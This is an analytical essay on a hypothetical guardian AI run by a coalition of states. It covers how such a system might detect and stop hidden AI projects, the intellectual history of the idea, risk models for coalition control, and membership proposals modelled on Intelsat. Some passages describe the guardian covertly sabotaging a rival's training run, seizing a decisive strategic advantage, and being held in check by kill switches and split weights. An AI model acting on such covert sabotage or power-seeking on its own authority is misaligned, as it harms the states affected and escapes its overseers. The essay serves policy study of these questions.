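# A Guardian AI Run by a Coalition of States: Resistance from Outsiders and Defection by Members

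## What a coalition guardian is

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence with enough power and authority to prevent certain catastrophes anywhere in the world, such as a war between great powers or the building of another dangerous AI. It would not govern in other ways, such as by setting taxes, running schools or choosing governments. A coalition guardian is a guardian AI that takes its instructions from a group of allied states. Those states are its members, and all other states are outsiders. One member, the host state, would probably have most of the guardian's computers and developers on its soil.

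Theorists came up with the idea of a guardian AI about twenty-five years ago but paid little attention to states. More recent proposals call for governments to run AI projects jointly. A guardian run by a coalition would act on the whole world but answer only to the coalition's members, which gives outsiders a reason to resist it. Members would also be tempted to take over such a powerful system, or to copy it before leaving the coalition.

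### A hidden project, step by step

Suppose a coalition has a guardian and has banned everyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. A state outside the coalition never accepted the ban. Its government moves tens of thousands of AI chips to a site beside a hydroelectric dam and registers the site as an aluminium smelter.

The guardian AI would begin with records. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so it could notice when a large consignment never reaches a known data centre. Satellites can measure the heat coming off a building's roof. If a building gives off as much heat as an aluminium smelter but ships no aluminium, it may be a hidden data centre. This evidence is suggestive but not proof, because the chips might be used for weather forecasting or for an ordinary cloud business whose owner is avoiding import duty. At this stage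 the guardian could produce only a probability, say 80 per cent.

Somebody then has to decide whether 80 per cent is enough. A low threshold means the guardian will sooner or later wreck a harmless data centre in a country that never agreed to the guardian's existence, while a high one risks letting the one real project finish before enough evidence has come in.

If the answer is to act, the guardian could use persuasion, sabotage or force. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists these in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) as ways a leading AI project might keep others from developing superintelligence. In the dam case, the guardian could privately show the government the evidence and offer medicines or energy technology in return for closing the site. Sabotage could mean corrupting the training so that the finished model is useless, perhaps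 without the engineers ever learning why. Force would mean destroying the power lines or the building. The engineers would still know what they knew before, so the guardian would have to keep watching afterwards.

Software could do most of this work, but people would still have to decide which projects are forbidden, how sure the guardian must be, and who approves the use of force. With a coalition guardian, the members make those decisions, and the country with the dam has no vote.

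A guardian is only one way to pursue the same end. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, describes a plan in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 without one. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and states deliberately keep one another's AI computers at risk of destruction. That plan relies on rivals being able to see and hurt each other, rather than on one system being stronger than all of them, as a guardian does.

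### Weights, specifications and decisive advantage

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Setting them is slow and expensive, but the result is a set of files that somebody can copy. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further to behave differently. Where the files are stored is therefore a political question, because a member with a full copy in its own data centre has something close to its own guardian.

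A model specification is a document that sets out how an AI should behave, including what it should refuse and whose orders take priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish specifications for their models, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Developers train a model towards the document, but this does not guarantee that the model will follow it in every case. A guardian's specification would contain the rules that mattered at the dam, including the threshold of proof. No specification can foresee every situation. According to Forethought, the most obvious arrangement would give a project's governing board the final say on unclear passages and proposed changes. In that case, who sits on the board may matter more than how the specification is worded.

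A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state and keep that position. Forethought's examples, which it calls speculative, include raising an army very rapidly and disarming all other military powers without bloodshed. Analysts disagree about whether a lead in AI would ever be that large. A guardian might need a much smaller lead if most governments accepted and helped it, for instance by opening their data centres to inspection. The more governments refuse, the closer the guardian must come to a decisive advantage to do its job.

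### Where the idea comes from

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a book-length design for an AI that stays benevolent while it improves itself. Yudkowsky thought such an AI would probably bring about what he called the Sysop Scenario, named after the system operator who administers a computer network. One underlying operating system would run the solar system and step in when someone tried to harm someone else. In an illustration he immediately called a child's fantasy, a man can do whatever he likes with the matter he owns, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an error message.

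He wanted a single overseer because, if many superintelligent AIs each ran a community under whatever rules its founders liked, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor, even if most were decent. If attack is easier than defence, the aggressor conquers every community that lacks an impregnable shield. If defence is easier, a community's rulers can torture their own inhabitants for ever, because nobody outside can break in. A hundred AIs, each with an independent one per cent chance of turning aggressor, carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one aggressor, compared with one per cent for a single overseer of the same quality. This comparison makes the overseer look safer than it is, however, because nobody could stop one that went wrong.

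The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The machine version comes nearest to a guardian AI. People might hardly notice it day to day, since it could act merely as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that separate powers may never solve, but he worried that everything would depend on one agency. A badly run state today loses ground to its competitors, its people can emigrate, and it can learn from better-run neighbours. There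 would be no independent states outside a bad singleton to compete with it, take in its people or offer a better example.

A guardian AI has a much narrower mandate than a singleton, since it has no authority to tax or control territory, but it may be nearly as capable. A system that can shut down a project inside a nuclear-armed country can probably do much else there, so whether it keeps to its narrow task depends on its specification and the people who can rewrite it.

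Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, came closest to listing the requirements for a guardian AI in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with goals fixed in advance, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent technologies that threatened its task and help abolish disease and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from any action that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. He admitted that the figure was arbitrary, but he cared about having a time limit because a nanny looks after children only until they grow up.

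Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups can do ever greater damage with it, and that human monitoring is falling behind. He also thought a nanny AI that is forbidden to rewrite itself should be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly through unlimited self-improvement. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted this. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises their view that a safe nanny would require solutions to most, if not all, of the problems that a fully friendly AI poses. Fifteen years later, their doubt still has force. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a letter reported by The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*) that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will suffice for substantially more capable systems.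 A coalition guardian would need techniques that do suffice, because without them its members might be unable to control it.

### Who gives the instructions

None of these authors named the governments or people who should direct the machine. Yudkowsky came close to saying that nobody should. He wrote that the programmers do not even get to decide whether the Sysop Scenario is a good idea, because a Friendly AI would work that out from its moral principles and the facts. He had no more faith in a committee or in Congress. Bostrom's definition fits a republic and a tyranny equally well. Goertzel conceded that a nanny would "sort of" require a world government, and he saw two ways it could come about. Some party could build the nanny and install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments could cooperate more closely than they do today. He thought either was conceivable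 and did not choose between them.

A single state could run the guardian. That state would write the specification, its laws and officials would determine when the guardian acts, and every other country, including its allies, would be an outsider. This may also happen if nobody plans anything, because a government can use its police and army to take control of a decisive technology held by a domestic company.

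In a coalition, several governments agree on the guardian's specification and share decisions about thresholds and force. Forethought leans towards a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary arrangement, though it describes this view as weakly held and as one consideration among many. Because control is shared, a member can object when another tries to use the guardian for its own purposes. The objection only matters if members hold real power over the guardian's weights and computers, which depends on engineering as well as treaties.

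The guardian could also answer to all humanity, either through an institution in which every state or every person has a say, or by working out for itself what people want. Forethought thinks the institution is unlikely to be feasible, since the United States would have to give up a great deal of power. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) moved toward the second option. Goertzel describes its proposal as an AI whose task is to determine an integrated value system for humanity, and judged it extremely speculative. Such an AI would take orders from no government once it was running, but some government or company would still have to build and house it, and could interfere before it was finished.

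The boundaries between these answers are not sharp. A coalition that keeps admitting members eventually resembles the arrangement for all humanity. If one member hosts all the computers and can veto every decision, the coalition is hard to distinguish from a single state with allies.

### The position at the end of 2026

As of the start of December 2026 no intergovernmental guardian exists, and the most capable AI systems belong to companies, most of them in the United States and China. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article in Delo on how the two powers might tame AI, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers last year and one from British developers. The article adds that no US federal law makes these firms report safety incidents to the government. The firms also decide for themselves when to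 stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recounts the company's own pause in September and proposes shared limits on superintelligence. President Trump and the heads of the largest firms signed an accord at the White House that month, but it leaves audits to the companies' boards and lets no public authority impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Governments have agreed on little more among themselves. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The accord in that headline is the nearest thing to a coalition. The United States, Britain, Japan, India and six others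 promised to protect AI supply chains against theft, smuggling and attack, but not to build or direct an AI together. China's foreign ministry still responded by opposing closed, exclusive groupings. Britain hopes that the G20 will sign a compact on AI in November 2027, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports, while Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

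## Deciding whether a coalition should hold the guardian

No government has yet had to choose who should hold a guardian. Forethought's note contains the most explicit argument for a coalition, though it is about the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The argument also applies to a guardian because such a project could probably do everything a guardian does and much more.

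### How the first project could end up ruling

If developers learn to make an AI follow its specification reliably, the project's board would control the AI and, through it, the later systems it helps to build. If AI can do AI research, each advance might speed up the next, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. The project could go from AGI to superintelligence before anyone else had AGI, and might then hold a decisive strategic advantage. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing the weights or handing them to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to. Forethought thinks the first project could become a de facto world government in this sense.

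Much depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how much of it the project can manage without outside help. If the project still needs chips from a foreign factory, the supplier can refuse to sell them. Forethought does not know how any of this will turn out, and claims only that nobody can rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated explosion. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's note objected to its starting point, arguing that even an obedient superintelligence would soon let its masters make themselves more than human. On this view, humans would stay in charge only if the AGI deleted itself after giving governments the tools to prevent another AGI.

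Whether a project ends up ruling also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to rule, because its own government can take the project over. No higher authority can take over a government's project, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for making chips, until they got the weights. A consortium of governments is harder to threaten because it has more armed force, could contain the whole chip supply chain, and leaves fewer rivals outside.

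The countries best placed to restrain a lone American project are the ones that make its chips and the machines that make the chips. If they join a coalition, they give up their outside check on the project in exchange for a vote in it. A coalition is therefore more likely than a single state to end up ruling the world, though less likely to do so as an autocracy if members' votes have real influence. Forethought also concedes that government projects may be worse than private ones at keeping AI under control, and may concentrate power more because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

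### Why several governments may be safer than one

Forethought offers what it calls a very simplified model. Suppose that at any one time the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of having authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader tries to turn it into an autocracy. If *n* leaders would have to conspire, all of them must have such impulses, and the chance is 0.2 to the power *n*, which is 4 per cent for two leaders, 0.8 per cent for three and 0.16 per cent for four. The coalition's advantage grows over time. If five leaders succeed one another in a single state, each with a fresh 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them tries is 67 per cent. In a coalition of four countries, the chance that all four leaders conspire in at least one of five terms is below 1 per cent.

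The 20 per cent is a guess, but the more serious problem is that the model treats leaders as independent, when a war or a depression could push several democracies the same way at once. Suppose that one year in ten is a bad one, in which each leader has a 65 per cent chance of authoritarian impulses, and that in other years the chance is 15 per cent. Each leader's average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four have such impulses at once rises about elevenfold, from 0.16 to 1.8 per cent. On these numbers a coalition is still much safer than one leader, but by less than the simple model implies.

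There is little evidence on how closely democracies move together, and it concerns voters more than leaders. Pew Research Center's *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (2024) compares support in 2017 and 2023 for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and the courts. Among the eight countries that Forethought thinks most likely to join, support rose significantly in South Korea (from 23 to 35 per cent) and Germany (from 6 to 16), and did not fall significantly in any. Longer-term data are more reassuring. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* reports an analysis by The Economist of surveys since 1995, which found that support for strongmen grew a lot in flawed democracies but changed little in the freest countries.

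The model is also easy to misread, because *n* is the number of countries that would have to agree to subvert the project, which can be much smaller than the number that signed the treaty. If two members hold a majority of the votes, *n* is two. If one member hosts all the computers and can lock out the others' staff, *n* is one, and the risk is back at 20 per cent however many countries have joined.

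Raising *n* also makes the guardian less likely to act when it should. Suppose four members must each approve any use of force, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing a justified one because it fears retaliation or wants to protect its trade. The guardian would then fail to act 59 per cent of the time. A coalition can reduce this risk by requiring many votes to change the specification and fewer to act within it, but this gives up some safety, because the vetoes that block justified force also block misuse.

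### Why stop short of all humanity

The same reasoning seems to recommend adding everyone. Forethought gives several reasons against that, which it ranks from least to most controversial.

The least controversial argument for a coalition over a project that includes every country is feasibility, since the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. If campaigners held out for a project in which every country had a proper say, they might end up with no joint project, and the United States would go ahead alone, which could lead to something like autocracy. This is a guess about bargaining. It is plausible while American firms lead, but it would be weaker if China caught up, because the United States would then have less power to give up. The argument also counts somewhat against the coalition, since allies who could really overrule the United States would be asking for a large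 concession too.

The next reason is numerical. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, or eight multiplications by ten. Forethought says that going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more. That is about right for the coalition Forethought has in mind, whose eight likely members have roughly 750 million people between them. For a coalition of a hundred million, the remaining gain would be a factor of 80, or 1.9 orders.

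Counting this way assumes that every tenfold increase is an equal gain, so going from one ruler to ten is as good as going from 800 million people to eight billion. Forethought justifies this by saying that it cares here about the diversity of moral views, which makes it more likely that at least some of the people in charge are thoughtful and gives them something to compromise over. Adding people probably does bring diminishing gains in diversity. If one person in a million holds some moral view, a random sample of a hundred million people will include about a hundred who hold it, and including the rest of the world would add few new views. But the citizens of eight rich, allied countries are not a random sample. A view held by most Indians but few Germans might have only a handful of adherents in the coalition and no influence on its votes.

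The same yardstick gives little reason to prefer a coalition to a single democracy. The United States alone has about 340 million people, eight and a half orders of magnitude more than one ruler, and its seven likely partners add only about a third of an order. If the last order, out to all humanity, is too small to be worth fighting for, so is this smaller step. The argument from numbers therefore favours democracy over dictatorship, but the case for a coalition over a single democracy has to depend on the risk of autocracy, and so on whether the other members could really stop a leader who went bad.

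Someone who believes in equal votes would reject measuring representation in orders of magnitude. A coalition of 800 million represents 800 million more people than a dictator does, and including all eight billion adds another 7.2 billion, nine times as many. When a country doubles its electorate by giving women the vote, it gains 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which seems a poor measure of what the women gained. Forethought could reply that its question is how well the long-term future will go, and that most of the beings with a stake in that future (people not yet born, animals, perhaps digital minds) have no vote under either arrangement. That is a reasonable answer about the future, but it does not explain why the 7.2 billion people alive now and outside the coalition should have no say.

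The choice of yardstick also affects how much risk to take for a global arrangement. As a crude example, suppose that a coalition of 800 million people is certain to be available, and that a campaign for a global body would either succeed or leave the world with a single ruler. If we count people in orders of magnitude, the campaign is worth it only if its chance of success is above about 90 per cent, whereas 10 per cent is enough if we count heads. Failure would probably be milder in reality, since an American project with American elections is a likelier result than a single ruler. Even so, people who agree on the odds could want opposite policies because they use different yardsticks.

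### Checking the survey

Forethought's most controversial reason is that global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. As evidence, it reports that in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

The wording and the countries match a 2023 Pew survey. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries, ranging from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. Forethought reports the same 31 per cent for the likely members alone. The 64 per cent may be an average weighted by population, in which India counts for about two-fifths of the total.

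Pew's country-by-country results for the strong-leader question alone allow a rough test. The median is 23 per cent for the eight likely members and 26 per cent for the other sixteen countries. Weighting each country by population widens the gap to about 26 per cent for the eight against 48 per cent for all 24, though the 48 falls to about 34 without India. Which method is better depends on how a world body would vote. Forethought would have a point if each person had one vote, because India's population would then count in full. The medians are the better guide to a body with one vote per country, and most of the difference disappears there.

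Even the larger gap is weak evidence of how people would view a guardian, because Pew asked about governing their own country. An Indian who wants a strong prime minister has no obvious reason to want a strong American or Chinese leader in charge of the world. Majorities in all 24 countries also told Pew that representative democracy was a good system. The United States, the most likely host, is a partial exception to the rule that richer countries are less keen on strongmen. There, 26 per cent favoured one, more than in about half of the other countries.

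### Amodei's coalition and its critics

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a better-known proposal for a coalition in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He expects AI soon to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government with 100 million of these geniuses could, for example, assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If such power is coming, he wants democracies to have it first, partly because AI could also make repression permanent. Anthropic gives the same reason in its policy statement, saying that governments accountable to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from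 the export controls Amodei recommends.

His coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI and against it, spread the economic benefits, and reject AI-powered repression at home. He wants membership to become steadily more attractive, and staying out less so, until ideally the whole world has joined. But each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, and members would not run an AI jointly. The coalition would be a trade bloc and a defence pact, and the most capable systems would stay with the companies and governments that built them, so someone could accept the whole proposal and still oppose a coalition guardian.

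The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects to the logic of walling off autocracies. Jordan Ryan (2026) makes a more detailed criticism in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, arguing that the dangers Amodei describes do not stop at the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI that escaped control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Ryan concludes that the rules must apply everywhere the risks do, and that a closed group will struggle with verification because inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, which the coalition often does not trust. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He would start a process on verification in the UN General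 Assembly, give the most exposed countries a central part in setting standards, and place the power to restrict dangerous systems in a body broader than any one coalition.

The argument about borders is strong against Amodei's coalition, which has little hold over a laboratory in a country that never joined. It is weaker against a coalition guardian, which is designed to act in such places. Risks that cross borders show that somebody must be able to act across borders, but it takes a further argument to show that everybody must have a vote. The nuclear precedent is similarly mixed, because the treaty has very broad membership but lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others must renounce them. Ryan acknowledges that inspection can fail, as when the United States abandoned a decade of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons in 2001. He takes this as a reason to begin work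 on verification early.

### Should those subject to a guardian share in it?

Ryan's other objection, about legitimacy, applies more strongly to a guardian than to Amodei's coalition. He argues that those who must comply with rules should have had some part in shaping them. This is close to what political philosophers call the all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone subject to a power should share in directing it. People often use that principle to justify giving the vote to all who must obey a country's laws, however poor or ill-informed they are. A guardian that can shut down a project anywhere has, in a sense, eight billion subjects. The coalition's eight likely members contain about 9 per cent of them, and the United States alone about 4 per cent. Anyone who holds the principle strictly will reject control by either, and will see the coalition as only slightly better.

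A defender of the coalition might reply that a guardian with a narrow mandate does not rule anybody. A villager may stop his neighbour poisoning their shared well without a vote in the neighbour's household. This argument works for plain cases but less well for the dam, where the coalition had an 80 per cent suspicion, had set its own standard of proof and was operating a more powerful AI than any it would let others build. The coalition was accuser, judge and competitor at once, so it was doing more than defending itself.

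Giving a government a vote may not give its people a say, because a dictatorship's vote may represent only the dictator. This is the best reason for Forethought's reluctance to give authoritarian countries much formal power, but it does not justify leaving out India, Brazil or France, which hold elections and are not among the eight.

Forethought's answer is a temporary coalition whose members would bind themselves to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It argues that designing a world government is very hard, and that people would do it better after more thought and with AI to help them. Meanwhile, outsiders would receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. I find the case for an interim stage persuasive, but the members would still hold the guardian when the term ran out, and outsiders could not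 enforce the promise to renegotiate. Benefits also would not make up for having no say. Ryan complains that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of what the coalition might choose to distribute.

### When each answer looks best

A single state looks best when there is very little time. If a dangerous project elsewhere is months from completion, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate would come too late. One government can decide faster and has fewer sites from which a thief could copy the weights. But everything then depends on that state's own courts, legislature and elections. Amodei wants democracies to lead but does not take those institutions for granted, and he suggests that a legal review panel or the judiciary might hold an off switch over a government's most powerful AI systems.

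A coalition looks best when there is time to negotiate, when one project could get far ahead of the rest, and when Washington would refuse a global body but accept a smaller one. The other members must also be able to stop the strongest one. Recent polls make this last condition look more important. In spring 2026, 69 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were dissatisfied with how their democracy was working, the highest share among the eight likely members, compared with 39 per cent in South Korea and 40 per cent in Germany. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) reports that a median of 23 per cent of adults across 36 countries have confidence in the president's leadership of world affairs. Allies who distrust the United States, the likely host, have more reason to want a veto over the guardian and to doubt that the host would respect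 one.

An arrangement for all humanity looks best if AI advances slowly or spreads widely, so that nobody gains a decisive advantage. The guardian would then depend on governments opening their data centres voluntarily, which they are more likely to do for a body in which they have a vote. Such an arrangement also looks best if excluded powers could build a rival system or destroy the guardian's computers. How they would react is a separate question, but their consent matters more the stronger they are.

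These answers can also be combined. A coalition could run the guardian while a much broader body decided which projects to forbid, set the standard of proof and heard appeals. The country with the dam would still have no vote on whether the coalition acted that night, but it would have had a vote on the rule it was accused of breaking, and it could use an appeal to show that its chips were forecasting the weather.

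## Choosing the members

Each state that joins a coalition can bring money, chips or scientists, but it may also have a veto and give spies another place to steal the AI's weights. Nobody has published a membership plan for a guardian AI. The closest proposals are for joint AI projects and for a treaty to halt AI development, and three of them are detailed enough to compare.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a project with nine founding countries. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI" because it is modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Belfield, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature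 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that stops everyone from building superintelligence. MIRI expects superintelligence to be lethal if anyone builds it soon.

Forethought and MIRI would both limit the computing that anyone may use to train a model. Researchers measure this in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A limit of 10²⁷ is fifty times that amount, and a limit of 10²⁴ is a twentieth of it.

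| | Forethought | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Nine founders, then anyone who buys shares and keeps the rules | The United States, democratic allies and large companies | The United States and China, then any other state |
| Who pays | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Governments and companies | The states on the ruling council |
| Who builds | One or more companies under contract | Companies in partnership with governments | Nobody |
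| Who decides | The United States on most matters, a two-thirds majority on major ones | The United States, after consulting the others | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| What members give up | Training above 10²⁷ operations without approval | First claim on the newest chips | Training above 10²⁴ operations, some AI research and large unmonitored stocks of AI chips |

### Intelsat for AGI

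The nine founding members Forethought proposes are the eight likely members discussed above plus New Zealand. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. Forethought admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a broader one may not be feasible.

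Members would own the project in shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that keep to the training limit and do not attack members. Other governments and companies could buy the last 23 per cent in stages, which would help finance each new training run. Forethought expects the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Countries in good standing would apparently get their shares free. If the other shareholders covered that cost in proportion to their shares, the United States would owe about $580 billion and the other founders an average of about $21 billion each.

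Votes would follow shares, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include the choice of company, limits on what the model specification may contain, deployment, the release of weights and enforcement of the project's rules. If the project's AI became a guardian, an attack on the hidden data centre at the dam would presumably count as enforcement, so the United States would need at least five other founders to agree. Telling the guardian which countries to watch might count as routine, in which case the United States could do it alone.

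The draft treaty at the end of the note leaves out the requirement for six founders and keeps only the two-thirds of votes. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought more than 22 of the 23 per cent on sale, fewer than 78 per cent of the shares would carry votes, and America's 52 per cent would be a two-thirds majority by itself. Any real treaty would need to include the founders' rule.

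The project would hire existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought wants the project to have a long enough lead to stop for months at dangerous moments without a rival catching up, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The trade is a good one only if the project gets that lead, because otherwise AGI would arrive sooner and the project still couldn't pause safely.

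Members could still train smaller models, but above 10²⁷ operations they would need approval and would have to let the project check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. Half the project's computers would sit in the United States and half in other founding countries, whose leaders would hold kill switches and pieces of the encrypted weights. These terms would be temporary, and members would have to agree permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If an intelligence explosion took only a year, the project could have a decisive strategic advantage before the talks ended.

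Forethought suggests that the smaller democracies form a bloc first and then bargain with Washington. They could offer to share the cost, give American buyers priority access to chips, and make it easier to recruit scientists who would refuse to help one country dominate the rest. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, supply China instead, close their markets or build a rival project. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe that superintelligence is close. It also argues that the threats hardly need to be credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. That is a reasonable argument that the plan is feasible, but requiring so little is also the plan's main weakness, since the other eight members can only block what Washington has agreed to share.

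### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led it in communications satellites. Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in August 1962 to build a global satellite system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), no ally had pressed Washington to share the system. American officials wanted a propaganda victory and influence in poorer countries. They also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

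Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. COMSAT managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. That traffic included American domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii, which further raised the American share of the votes.

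Forethought gives that share as 60.1 per cent. Newcomers could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion, and this was supposed to keep the United States above 50.5 per cent. But a 17 per cent reduction would take 60.1 down to 49.9. The starting share was probably 61 per cent, which would fall to 50.6.

The Americans could veto anything, but for fourteen kinds of important decision they also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over matters such as budgets or launches, the Americans needed only 8.5 per cent. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

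The United States got its agreement quickly by negotiating with few countries and putting off the hardest questions. It kept the talks out of the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to stall and poorer countries to demand one vote per country. European governments bargained as a bloc. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

The United States promised to renegotiate in return for its majority. Talks on a definitive agreement began in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. The new terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent, regardless of how much the country used the satellites. COMSAT handed over management by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Each country had one vote in a new assembly, which operated alongside two other bodies with weighted voting.

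The United States did give up its majority about nine years after signing, as it had promised, which is evidence in favour of interim terms. But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States still needed other countries to approve ground stations and radio frequencies. Forethought concedes that Washington may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI is likely to grow. A host state with a decisive strategic advantage would also not need anyone's approval, so outsiders and junior members would have little to bargain with when the interim terms ran out.

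### Partnerships led by Washington

Belfield's closest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads and allied countries share the cost. The allies fall into three tiers by how much they pay, and higher tiers get more technology and earlier delivery. His partnership would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries. Its computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

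He would not ban private companies from training large models. Chipmakers would sell each new generation of chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, which could later pass them on to licensed firms in member states. The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow one training run at a time, so members could build trust before committing hundreds of billions of dollars.

Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could object or leave. He argues that this would still restrain Washington, because the partnership would have to act in ways that most members could accept, and a leader could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret with so many governments involved. Using his own judgement rather than measurements, he ranks an allied partnership above private and purely American projects on five of seven criteria, including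 safety and legitimacy. He ranks it second to an American project on security and last on feasibility.

An ally's threat to leave is strongest early on, while the United States still depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought points out that this dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. An ally with no vote and no control over the chip supply would have only persuasion.

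Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running the race to superintelligence through a program he called The Project. *AGI as National Security*, an online summary of the essay, describes the leading companies merging their work and Congress spending trillions. A coalition of democracies would join under an agreement like the Quebec Agreement, the secret 1943 pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb.

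The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent for junior members. On paper, neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. But as Belfield notes, Britain and Canada mostly handed over research and scientists, had no real part in decisions, and lost access to the bomb after the war. Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946. A coalition on this model would need protections that a later Congress could not simply repeal.

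### A project led by middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place with some influence over how companies deploy AI but no frontier developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the view that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but together they can keep some control over the technology they use.

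Belfield outlines a possible joint project without the United States that would combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been a start. But Belfield estimates that the infrastructure for a single training run of 10²⁹ operations would need hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

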